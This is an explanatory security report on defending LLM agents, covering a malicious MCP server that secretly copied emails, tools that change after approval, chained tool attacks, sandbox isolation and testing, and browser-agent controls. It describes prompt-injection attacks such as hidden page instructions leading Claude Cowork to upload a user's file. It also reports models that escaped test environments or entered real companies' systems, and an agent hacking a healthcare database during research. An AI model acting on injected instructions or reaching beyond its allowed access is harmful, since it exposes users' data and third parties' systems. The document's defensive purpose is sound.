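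The Hacker News (2025) reports that the malicious version came out on 17 September 2025 and that the developer later deleted the package from npm. Deleting the package doesn't remove it from machines where it is already installed. OSV, a public vulnerability database, listed the package as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) on 26 September, nine days after the release. There is good evidence of the malicious code but weaker evidence of its effect, because the claim of "thousands upon thousands" of stolen emails comes from Koi, which sells protection against such packages.

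Several common controls would have missed the change. Comparing the tool's old and new descriptions would have shown no difference, because the BCC was in the code. A checkpoint between the agent and the server would have recorded an ordinary request to email a customer, because the server added the extra recipient afterwards. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman says such servers also bypass DLP and email gateways. That is plausible here, because the messages could leave through Postmark without passing through the company's mail system.

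A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe until someone upgraded it, but one that first installed the package on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version. To avoid that, it could have checked Postmark's site to see who published the package, or run the server against a mock email service that records every recipient.

### Tools that change after approval

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, uses the term "rug pull" for a tool that turns harmful after users have come to trust it. The supplier might rewrite the description, add a back door to the code or move the service to another address. *MCP-38* attributes the problem to MCP's lack of a cryptographic check on tool definitions, and adds that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

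The best measurement of how often public servers change is Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which covers all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifier. Most of these changes were probably harmless, since rewritten descriptions were the most common. But 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their remote service to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

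These figures understate the problem because a server can change what its tools do without leaving a trace in the registry, which doesn't store tool definitions. A review can also go out of date quickly. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days.

### How common are flaws in public MCP servers?

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight types of weakness and found at least one apparent high-severity problem in 11.1% of them. Kraishan then checked a sample of the findings by hand and multiplied each type's rate by the share that proved real. The estimated rate of command injection, where a tool lets outside text run as a system command, fell from 1.06% to 0.18% because only 17% of the checked findings were real. The estimated share of servers with at least one high-severity problem fell to about 7.6%.

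At that rate, a company that picked ten servers at random would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.924^10) of getting at least one with a serious weakness. Most of these weaknesses were unsafe defaults, such as accepting network connections without authentication. The scanner found no poisoned tool descriptions, although it could have missed disguised ones. One person did all the checking, and a weakness in code doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit it.

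Researchers who contacted live servers found missing authentication far more often. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% required no authentication to use their tools. Most of the unauthenticated servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer records system intended for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records.

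*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a more alarming figure: 91.8% of 414 live servers lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth isn't necessarily open, though, and 29% of servers in Zhou and colleagues' data used a fixed token or API key instead. Padilla's more useful result is that active testing of the same servers uncovered 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Using OAuth doesn't guarantee that a server is secure, since Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could fully test.

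Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *VIPER-MCP*, counting only flaws for which they could produce a working attack. They found 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 open-source repositories. This is a minimum, because they looked for only three types. One of the 106 was in bytebot, a popular agent for operating a computer, where a crafted file path gave an attacker full control inside the agent's container.

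Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, and its number of security findings. Bytebot has 11,000 stars, so a buyer who relied on them would have trusted it. Silent changes were a better warning sign. Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding, possibly because careless maintenance causes both.

### Two safe tools, one leak

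A company can vet every tool and still create a vulnerability by combining two of them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as deletion. An attacker uses the first tool to save a script containing the forbidden command, then asks the second to run the script. The second tool checks only the request, not the script's contents, so it runs the script.

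Zha and colleagues built a scanner that looks for such chains and ran it on 10,121 servers. It produced 27,123 reports, about 31% of which involved more than one tool. They tested 20 of these multi-tool reports by hand and confirmed 19. None of the 19 attacks worked when they ran only the last tool in the chain, so testing that tool alone would have missed them. The scanner did not look for chains that span servers, although companies often combine tools from several.

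An LLM support agent that can search customer records and send email can leak data through a series of permitted calls. For example, a stranger writes that their company has merged with forty others and asks for the contact details on all the accounts. The model searches for each name, which the search tool allows, and puts the results in a reply, which the email tool also allows. A check that looks at each call separately would approve all of them, and the stranger would receive forty customers' records.

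The distributor can break the chain by not letting the model choose whose record to retrieve or where to send the reply. The search tool should get the sender's address from the harness and return only the matching customer's record. The email tool should send replies only to the address stored in that record. If an attacker forges a customer's address, that customer's details then go only to that customer. If the sender matches no record, the agent can answer general questions but can't use the search tool.

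Other combinations remain, since the agent's six tools (record search, shared drive, browser, Python, refunds and email) make 15 pairs, and a seventh tool would add six more. The distributor should first test the six pairs in which one tool reads private data and the other can send it out. These pair record search or the shared drive with email, the browser or Python. The tests should also run across sessions, since Python could save a record to a file in one session and the agent could attach it to an email in another. Formal tracking of data flows can catch more of these paths, but it takes more work to build.

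### Approving a tool and keeping it approved

OpenAI advises companies to treat each integration as granting the agent a capability, and to keep a registry of approved tools and the agents that may use them. The registry entry for the support agent's email tool might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Source | The email provider's own repository, which the distributor found through the provider's website |
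| Version | One exact release, with a checksum of its files |
| Definition | A saved copy of the tool's name, description and parameters |
| Effects | Sends one message to the address in the customer's record and contacts only the email provider |
| Permitted agents | The support agent |
| Off switch | Two named people, one of them on call at night |

The entry on effects takes the most work, because someone has to run the tool in a test environment and record what it does. For the email tool, the tester lists every recipient and every network address the tool contacts. If postmark-mcp's users had repeated this test before upgrading, the extra recipient would have appeared in the results.

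A gateway between agents and tools then enforces the registry by applying policy to each call and recording it. The harness connects only to the gateway, which offers the agent only the tools on its allow list. Each time a server presents its tools, the gateway compares their definitions with the saved copies. If the parcel-tracking tool gains a "notes" field, the gateway withholds it until the owner has reviewed the change. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because they can tell little about what an update can do from the name of a familiar service.

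A checksum works only for software that the distributor runs itself. The operator of a remote server can change its code at any time without changing the version number or the definition. For these servers, Kraishan suggests recording the host at first use and alerting the user if it changes. The gateway can also make the same harmless test call regularly and compare the results. In an experiment in *ProbeID* (2026), such a check reduced the share of corrupted calls after a rug pull from 6.3% to 1.7%. The check can also raise false alarms, as when one tool in the study appeared to have changed because of a difference on the researchers' own machine.

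The distributor should check every tool on a schedule, including those that have never changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked registry descriptions for 89 days and found that focusing checks on descriptions that had changed before missed too many later changes.

A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. An employee can install an MCP server on a laptop and connect an assistant to it directly, so the distributor also has to restrict which servers its managed devices may run. A server can also take extra actions after it receives a legitimate call, so the network should limit which addresses the server can contact.

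To switch a tool off, the distributor first blocks it at the gateway, which stops new calls, and then revokes the tool's keys, because a malicious server could keep using them without the agent. For a package like postmark-mcp, it would also have to remove the installed copies and work out which emails went out after the upgrade. The team should rehearse these steps before launch, including once at night.

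## Isolating agents that run code

A gateway can check the order number and amount in a refund request, but it can't reliably predict what a Python program the model has written will do. The distributor therefore has to limit what the program can reach when it runs.

### What an agent's code can reach

Coding agents usually get a shell, a command line from which they can start any other program on the machine. Python gives the support agent nearly the same power, because a Python script can start a shell.

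On an employee's laptop, the code normally runs with the employee's own permissions. It can read the employee's documents and any access keys other programs have saved, and contact every internal system the laptop can. A company server holds fewer personal files, but it often stores database passwords and may connect to systems that no laptop can reach. In a provider's cloud, the code can't open the company's files unless someone uploads or connects them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that code in its claude.ai chat service runs in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, so the main concern is protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and isolating customers from one another. Wherever the code runs, it can still leak the files the agent is working on.

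These risks remain even if a harness asks permission before it runs something. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, opening a downloaded project could run commands from the project's settings before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. For example, even if the distributor's email tool sends replies only to a customer's registered address, a script could contact an outside mail server directly.

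Agents that run code need isolation even when the model has its own defences against malicious instructions. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeats. The instruction came from the user, so there was no suspicious outside text for the model's defences to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack.

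### Types of sandbox

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and send data over the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these operations.

| Type | What it isolates | What it shares with the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux | Chosen files and network access | The kernel, and any files the rules leave readable | Very little delay; the agent can use the tools already on the machine |
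| Container | The program's view of files, processes and the network | The kernel | Quick to start, but someone has to package the software it needs |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The same, plus most direct contact with the host's kernel | The machine, and the host kernel beneath gVisor | Some operations run slower and some software doesn't work |
| Small virtual machine (microVM), such as Firecracker | A whole operating system with its own kernel | The hardware, and the software that runs virtual machines | Slower to start, with fixed memory and often no graphics processor |

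An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so code that takes over that kernel controls everything on the machine. *Isolation Levels*, documentation from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, explains how gVisor and microVMs provide stronger isolation. With gVisor, an attack written for the host's kernel reaches gVisor's replacement kernel instead. In a microVM, an attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel is still confined to that virtual machine.

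How much stronger isolation limits an agent depends on the job. In one of METR's microVM configurations, a loop could start about 35 programs a second, one after another, compared with about 410 in a less restricted configuration. The slower configuration waited for each start to be recorded, and this accounted for more of the difference than the virtual machine did. A job that starts Python once to produce a report would hardly be affected. The same microVMs can move only about 8 GiB of data in and out, which would matter more for training a model than for adding up refunds.

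Isolation can also make an agent more convenient. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work inside it without asking. The first version of Claude Cowork, however, ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid Cowork's activity from companies' endpoint security software.

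Anthropic recommends choosing isolation according to how well users can supervise the agent. Most customer service staff can't judge a shell command the way a developer might, and nobody watches the support agent at night. The agent may also write scripts that follow instructions in strangers' emails. The distributor should therefore use gVisor or a microVM. Researchers have found flaws in every type of sandbox, so the distributor also needs to install updates promptly and keep valuable data and credentials out of the sandbox.

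### A configuration for the support agent's reports

Suppose the support agent produces reports on refunds by product. It needs order numbers, product codes, amounts and reasons, but no customer names or addresses. The distributor could run each script in a new microVM on its own server, with these settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Inputs | One file of the month's refunds, without customer details, read-only |
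| Writable folder | One empty folder of 1 GB, which the server deletes after the run |
| Stored secrets | None in the files, the code or the system settings |
| Network | Read requests to one part of the internal product catalogue, through a proxy |
| Time and computing power | 10 minutes, two processors and 4 GB of memory |
| Attempts and spending | Five attempts and $2 per report, with at most 20 reports a day |

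The server copies the finished report to a folder for employees before it deletes the working folder. The email tool has no access to either folder, so the agent can't save data in one session and attach it to an email in another.

If a column is missing from the input file, the model might keep rewriting the script all night. These time and spending limits cap the reports at $40 and 1,000 minutes of running time a day. Software outside the microVM has to enforce both limits, because a script could change any limit it controlled.

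The script needs product names from the catalogue, and the catalogue requires a key. The script can use the catalogue without ever holding the key:

1. The script sends a request without a key. The microVM's network lets it contact only the proxy, which runs outside.
2. The proxy checks the host, the type of request and the part of the catalogue it asks for.
3. The proxy removes any credential the script included and adds the distributor's key.
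4. The catalogue answers, and the proxy passes the answer back.

E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, documents a similar arrangement in which a proxy outside the sandbox inserts stored secrets into requests. For encrypted web traffic, the proxy has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again, so the microVM must trust the proxy's certificate. As with the refund tokens, a manipulated script can make permitted requests without stealing the key, so the key should give access only to the catalogue.

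Network rules can be precise. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* (2026), its NemoClaw software blocks all outbound connections by default and can limit each exception to a particular program, port, request type and path. The rules also have to cover non-web traffic. Docker's *Network policies* describes a sandbox that sends web traffic through a filtering proxy and blocks other connections to outside services. The distributor should check that its own rules cover DNS lookups and both IPv4 and IPv6.

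Network access can also change during a job. An example from Vercel loads the data first, restricts the network while the agent's code runs, and then opens one host to deliver the results. If the product catalogue is small, the distributor could copy it into the microVM beforehand and give the script no network access, which would be simpler and safer than using the proxy.

These settings don't apply to tools that run on a model provider's servers, such as web search or hosted code execution. METR advises treating each such tool as a grant of network access. The provider runs the support agent's harness, so the distributor should also ask the provider to switch off its hosted code execution. Otherwise the model could run scripts on the provider's servers, outside the distributor's sandbox.

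### Approved hosts that accept anyone's uploads

A list of approved hosts can fail to prevent data theft even when the sandbox enforces it correctly. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated this in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. Cowork's code could contact only a short list of hosts, which Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, describes as a protection against this kind of theft. The list included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work, but that service accepts uploads from any Anthropic customer. A document with hidden instructions led Cowork to upload a user's confidential file to an attacker's account, and nobody had to approve the upload.

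PromptArmor reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger found the flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, but Anthropic's own account confirms how the theft worked.

Anthropic now treats approving a host as granting every capability the host offers. It added a proxy that passes requests to its service only if they carry the token issued to that Cowork session, so the proxy rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. The distributor can run its proxy outside the microVM, where the proxy can still identify which microVM sent a request and a script that takes over the microVM can't alter the proxy.

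The same problem affects cloud storage, code-sharing sites and any other service where strangers can open accounts. Suppose the distributor approved a storage service so that scripts could save reports there. A manipulated script could save them to a stranger's account at the same address. Limiting the type of request wouldn't help, because the legitimate upload and the theft would use the same type. The proxy would have to check which account receives the data. If it can't, the script should leave the report in its folder for the distributor's own software to collect.

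Anthropic writes that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, while the proxy it built itself failed. Though this is one company's experience, it is a good reason for the distributor to use an established proxy and test its own rules especially carefully.

### Security tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left access open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of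 real data. Anthropic initially contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's incident also resulted from a configuration error. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and, according to Google, stopped each time it identified the company as real. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that the same issue had affected the other developers. OpenAI's models, by contrast, exploited an unknown flaw to leave their test environment and then reached Hugging Face.

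These cases don't show how often a reporting agent would attack another company, because the testers had told the models to break into systems and Anthropic's models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research, so the risk may not be limited to security tests.

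The lesson from the isolation failure is easier to apply to other deployments. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Checking the network from outside before the tests began could have revealed the open connection.

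Reading a sample of the agent's logs would probably not have revealed the incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 random complete logs would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

### How to test a sandbox

A script inside the sandbox can't reliably report whether the sandbox works. It might record a connection as failed because no answer came back, even though its data had already left. It might also wrongly report a weakness. METR notes that some sensitive system functions look open inside gVisor but are imitations that don't affect the host. Testers should judge an escape attempt by whether it reached the host.

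The distributor therefore needs to observe the results from outside. It can set up a test server on the internet that records every contact, and put a file with a unique code on the machine that runs the microVMs. It should first contact the test server from an unrestricted machine, because an empty record is uninformative if the server wasn't recording.

| What the test script tries | What should happen |
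|---|---|
| Contact the test server by name, by numeric address and without using web traffic | The test server records nothing |
| Send the catalogue a request with a different test key | The catalogue's log shows only the distributor's usual key, or no request |
| Read the file on the host and change the input file | The code appears nowhere in the output, and the input file is unchanged |
| Search the microVM for passwords and keys | It finds none, but permitted catalogue requests still work |
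| Run for an hour and fill the folder | The server stops it after 10 minutes, and other jobs continue normally |
| Leave a file behind for the next run | The next run can't find it |
| Produce an ordinary report | The report is correct and reaches the employees' folder |

The proxy and the server should keep their logs outside the microVM. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise isolating agents so that they can't write to logs. This isolation also stops a manipulated script from deleting evidence of a failed test.

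As with prompt injection, fixed tests aren't enough. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise these tests closely and run them without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The distributor could hire specialists to do this before launch and after major changes.

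Anthropic also asks its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. The distributor can automate the quick network and file checks, run them each time it starts a microVM, and refuse to run the agent's script if any fail. It should repeat the full set whenever it changes the microVM's software, the proxy or the network rules. It must also do so when it moves to another sandbox provider, because METR warns that network protections differ between providers.

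The ordinary report also needs testing with a missing input file. Anthropic found that agents often look for other routes when they can't complete a task as intended. If the refund file is missing, the server should report the error to an employee instead of starting the script.

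## Securing agents that use a web browser

A browser agent has to open websites that other people control, and it often acts on them using someone's logins, whereas a script that produces reports can work with almost no outside access.

### How a browser agent reads and acts

The agent receives a web page as text, a screenshot or both. The text usually comes from the page's underlying structure, which includes its headings, links, buttons and form fields. The model outputs an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a field, and the browser carries it out.

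The text version of a web page can include words that a person wouldn't see, such as white text on a white background. A legitimate site can also contain text written by an attacker. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives the examples of user reviews and iframes, which display content from another site inside a page.

Browsers have long protected websites from one another. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin (the protocol, host and port in a web address) can't read pages from another. Chrome adds Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes. If a supervisor at the distributor has a supplier's page open in one tab and company mail in another, the supplier's page can't read the mail.

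An agent in that browser can read both. Websites recognise a signed-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends with each request, whether a person or an agent made the click. Suppose the supervisor asks the agent to check the supplier's page for a recall, and the page contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, copying a confidential message from the mail tab and submitting it through the supplier's contact form. The agent moved the text between origins itself, so no script had to. It could also have opened the refund service, where it would have had the supervisor's $5,000 limit instead of its own $200 limit.

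Parker describes this as effectively a bypass of Site Isolation. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* describes research called BioShocking, in which malicious web content tricked browsing agents with access to logged-in accounts into exposing credentials.

### Where to run the browser

What a manipulated agent can do depends heavily on which browser it uses.

| Browser | What the agent can reach | What the company can see |
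|---|---|---|
| The employee's own | Every site the employee is signed in to, including internal ones | Whatever its browser policies, DLP and device software cover |
| A separate profile on a company device | Public sites, internal sites open to that device, and accounts someone has signed in to in that profile | Device and network activity, and browser activity if the company manages the profile |
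| A remote browser run by a provider | Public sites, and accounts someone has signed in to there | The employee's connection to the provider; anything more has to come from the provider's records |

An agent has the most access in the employee's own browser, but a company is also likely to have the most controls there. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) states that Edge's blocks on copying and pasting still apply when AI does the work. The websites' logs are less helpful because, as with the warehouse planner's script, they normally show only the employee's name.

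A separate profile has its own cookies, so the agent starts without the employee's logins. The company can then give it accounts with fewer rights, such as a supplier account that can view orders but not place them. According to Anthropic, the browser built into its desktop app also has no access to the user's logins unless the user imports cookies from another browser. However, Anthropic allows these imports by default on its business plans. If an administrator later turns them off, cookies already imported remain until they expire or the user clears them, so blocking imports works best before anyone starts using the browser.

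A remote browser keeps hostile pages off the employee's device and normally can't reach the company's internal network. But a remote browser that starts without logins may later allow them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described a remote browser that worked only on public pages and stopped if a site required a sign-in or payment. OpenAI now lets users sign in, and keeps each session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Notebookcheck pointed out that the documentation had ruled this out shortly before. A company that approved the July version because it had no logins would need to review the browser again.

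The remote browser also signs its requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the signatures are meant to let website owners verify that the requests come from ChatGPT. The distributor could use them to check whether ChatGPT is visiting its own customer portal, but it would need other records to learn which employee set the task.

A remote browser without logins is the safest of these choices for public pages. A task that needs an account should use a separate browser profile and a dedicated account. An agent should use an employee's own browser only when the employee is watching and the task can't be done with a more limited account.

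### What the common controls can stop

Administrators can give a browser agent an allow list of sites it may open or a block list of sites it may not. An allow list is safer because an attacker can register a new address that no block list contains. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends starting with a restrictive list, as does Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025). But an approved site can still contain untrustworthy content. If anyone can open an account on the site, it can also receive stolen data, as happened with Claude Cowork's approved upload service.

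A company-wide list of approved sites is also too broad for most tasks. With 40 approved sites, an agent can carry data from one site to another in 40 × 39 = 1,560 ways. If a task needs only two sites, limiting the agent to those sites leaves two routes, or one if the agent can read the first site but not enter anything there. Removing a few sites from the company-wide list would eliminate far fewer routes.

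Logged-out browsing removes the user's authority on every site, so a manipulated agent can't read the user's mail or place an order from the user's account. It doesn't protect information that the agent got from other sources. If the harness has already put a customer's record in the prompt, the agent can type it into a public form without signing in.

Hiding passwords from the model gives less protection than logged-out browsing. In OpenAI's remote browser, another model checks the password request for signs of phishing, and users then enter their passwords in a form that the agent's model can't see. This protects the password, but once the user has logged in, a manipulated agent can misuse the account without knowing the password.

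Many products ask the user to confirm before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message. This can stop an unwanted payment if the software detects that the action needs confirmation and the user reads the request. It protects less well against data theft, because an agent can read a mailbox without buying or sending anything, and can then leak the text by opening a web address that contains it.

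Blocking downloads keeps malicious files off the device, but blocking uploads does more to prevent data theft. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes separate controls for downloads and uploads, which administrators can set for each site. An agent that can't upload a customer list may still be able to paste it into a comment box, so blocking uploads works best on sites where the agent can't type either.

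### Google's design for Chrome

Google combined several of these controls in the design that Parker published in December 2025. The design's main model, the planner, reads pages and proposes actions. Google trains the planner to resist known attacks but assumes that a malicious page may still manipulate it, so the other parts of the design check or restrict what it does.

The User Alignment Critic is a separate model that approves or rejects each action before the browser carries it out. It receives the user's goal and a description of the proposed action, but no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a page can't reach it directly. In the supervisor's case, opening the mail tab would not help to check for a recall, so the critic should reject that action. The planner then has to try something else, and can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

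Chrome also limits which origins the agent can use in each task. A gating function, which is likewise shielded from web content, decides which of the origins that the planner proposes are relevant. The full design has two sets:

- **Read-only origins:** the agent can see their content but can't click or type there.
- **Read-writable origins:** the agent can also act on them.

For the recall check, the supplier's site would be read-only and the mail site would be in neither set. Chrome would not send the model content from the mail site, or from an advertisement in an iframe whose origin was in neither set. When the model writes a web address, a fixed rule allows only known, public addresses, which makes it harder to hide stolen text in the address.

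In Chrome, a classifier checks each page for prompt injection while the planner works. The agent must also ask the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with Google's password manager. Parker makes a weaker claim about purchases and messages, writing that the agent "will try to pause" before them. Chrome can check sensitive sites against a list, but recognising every button that commits the user to something is harder.

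The critic's isolation is an advantage over asking the planner to check its own work. But the critic compares actions with the user's goal, so it helps less when the goal is vague. If the supervisor says "deal with my inbox", forwarding a message to a stranger could appear to fit the request. The critic also can't detect a false recall notice, because it doesn't read the page and the resulting refund would match the task.

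At launch, Google's origin limits tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent could act on any site it was allowed to read. In a task that needed both mail and the supplier's site, the limits alone would not have stopped the agent from copying a message into the supplier's form. Parker said that Google would tune the system after seeing how people used it, and offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking its security boundaries. The post describes automated attack tests but gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the defences work.

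Google has since announced that administrators can turn on the feature, called auto browse, for eligible Workspace users in the United States (Still and Berschadski, *New ways to navigate the AI era*, April 2026). It also added browser extension data that helps security teams spot unusual agent activity. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists policies for turning on auto browse and for allowing or blocking particular addresses, but it also has a note that auto browse isn't available to managed users. This conflicts with the April announcement, so an administrator should check availability with a managed test account.

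### Comparing the administrators' settings

All four large providers let administrators restrict sites, but the settings differ in what they cover and in what happens if nobody changes them.

| Provider | Site rules | Other controls | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allow or block by default, with exceptions for each origin | Uploads, downloads, developer access, saved approvals, import of cookies and passwords | These settings cover the desktop app and Chrome extension; the remote browser isn't on the list |
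| Anthropic | One allow list and block list for the Chrome extension and built-in browser | Access by role, cookie import, a password manager link | The extension and built-in browser are normally on by default |
| Google | Allowed and blocked addresses | An on/off policy; confirmation for purchases and emails | Whether auto browse works for the company's managed accounts |
| Microsoft | No browsing until an administrator allows sites; blocks override permissions | The user handles sign-in and final submission | Still a preview in May 2026, and closed to customers in the European Economic Area |

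The Microsoft entry comes from *Configure browsing with Copilot*. Its default is the safest of the four because the browsing agent stays off until an administrator enables it. The administrator can then use a single switch to approve Microsoft's own list of common work sites, which is convenient but allows sites that the administrator's company may never have considered.

OpenAI's controls are the most detailed, and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* date them to 3 September 2026. Users of the remote browser choose whether ChatGPT asks before it opens a new site. They can allow every site, though OpenAI advises against it. An administrator can prevent this by disabling cloud tasks. *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains how to disable them by role while still allowing work on the employee's own computer.

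OpenAI lets administrators set one group's policy to stop later policies from applying, including the company-wide baseline. If the baseline contained the block list, an exception for the sales team could remove the list for that team without anyone noticing. After each change, administrators should check OpenAI's preview of the policy that a chosen user would get.

Defaults can change. In August 2026, Anthropic described its built-in browser as off by default on Enterprise plans. By November, it described the browser as on unless the customer had turned it off. A security team that wants the browser off should explicitly set it to off, even if it is off already.

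Like Copilot's DLP policies, these settings can take effect too slowly to stop an attack in progress. Changes can take up to 90 minutes to reach devices for Microsoft's settings and up to 24 hours for Google's Gemini settings. In an emergency, ending the affected account's sessions at the websites themselves is faster.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, before most of these settings existed, the research firm Gartner published a report called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes its advice that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* gives the main reasons:

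- Default settings put convenience ahead of security.
- Malicious content could manipulate the agent, or a phishing site could capture credentials.
- The agent could make mistakes, including expensive purchases.
- Employees could have the agent complete their security training for them.

Some security practitioners replied that blanket bans don't last, and that companies should assess the AI service behind each browser and allow some uses under supervision. Gartner thought the risks were unlikely to disappear and that cautious organisations might need to keep the ban for a long time.

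The advice suited the products of the time, such as OpenAI's Atlas browser. *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* advised companies to use Atlas only with low-risk data, and said the browser had no site lists of its own and sent no activity to OpenAI's compliance logs. According to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

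That move makes a ban harder to apply. A company could block Atlas like any other program, but similar agents now come inside Chrome and Edge, as extensions, in desktop apps and on remote machines. To follow Gartner's advice, a company has to block the agents in all of these places. It should also check for a newer Gartner report before renewing a block, since the original title limits the advice to "for now".

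The new settings address some of Gartner's concerns better than others. An allow list can keep an agent away from unknown phishing sites and the training portal, but it can't block hostile text on an approved site or prevent the agent from placing a mistaken order with an approved supplier. The most sensible policy today is probably to block browser agents by default and allow them for named tasks, on a short list of sites, with accounts that can do little damage. Companies that can't enforce those limits still have good reason to follow Gartner's advice.

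### Setting up the support agent's supplier checks

The support agent visits suppliers' websites only to check batches for known faults. If a supplier publishes its recalls as a data feed, the distributor should use that and avoid the browser. For the other suppliers, it can replace the agent's general browser with a tool that does only this check:

1. The support agent asks for a check on an order. Ordinary software takes the batch number from the order record and looks up the supplier's recall page in a list that two employees maintain. The model never writes the address.
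2. The distributor's server starts a browser in a new microVM, with no cookies, saved passwords or extensions. The proxy outside allows read requests to that supplier's site and blocks everything else, including downloads and form submissions.
3. A separate model session reads the page. It gets the batch number and the page, but no email, customer record or access to other tools. It can scroll and follow links within the site.
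4. The session returns "notice found", "no notice" or "unclear". Software rejects any other answer and saves a screenshot for employees.
5. The server deletes the microVM. The result remains valid for the rest of the day, so 30 complaints about one batch lead to a single visit.

Hidden instructions on the page can no longer send the agent to another site, and the session that reads them has no customer data to leak. They also can't put a fraudulent phone number into a reply to a customer, because the support agent receives nothing but one of the three answers. Some suppliers' pages will fail to load because they depend on other sites. The distributor can allow those hosts for that supplier after checking what they do, or have an employee look at the page.

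As with hosted code execution, the distributor should ask its provider to switch off any other browsing tool the agent has.

### What a malicious supplier page could still cause

Suppose an attacker breaks into a supplier's website and posts a false recall for a batch of $180 valves. The reading session correctly returns "notice found". Customers who own those valves ask for refunds, and the support agent issues them. Each refund is below the $200 limit, so the refund service could pay 50 refunds a day, or $9,000, without human approval. The site list and the separate session would have worked as intended, because the agent read the right page and reported its contents accurately.

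A false recall of the $240 pump would go to an employee for approval. This review helps only if the employee checks the claim somewhere other than the supplier's page, which will show the same notice. The employee should call the supplier on a number the distributor already has, not one from the page.

The distributor can apply the same check to smaller refunds. For example, the refund service could allow five automatic refunds per notice and hold the rest until an employee has confirmed the notice. The false valve recall would then cost at most $900. The service would have to count refunds by notice, in addition to its daily total.

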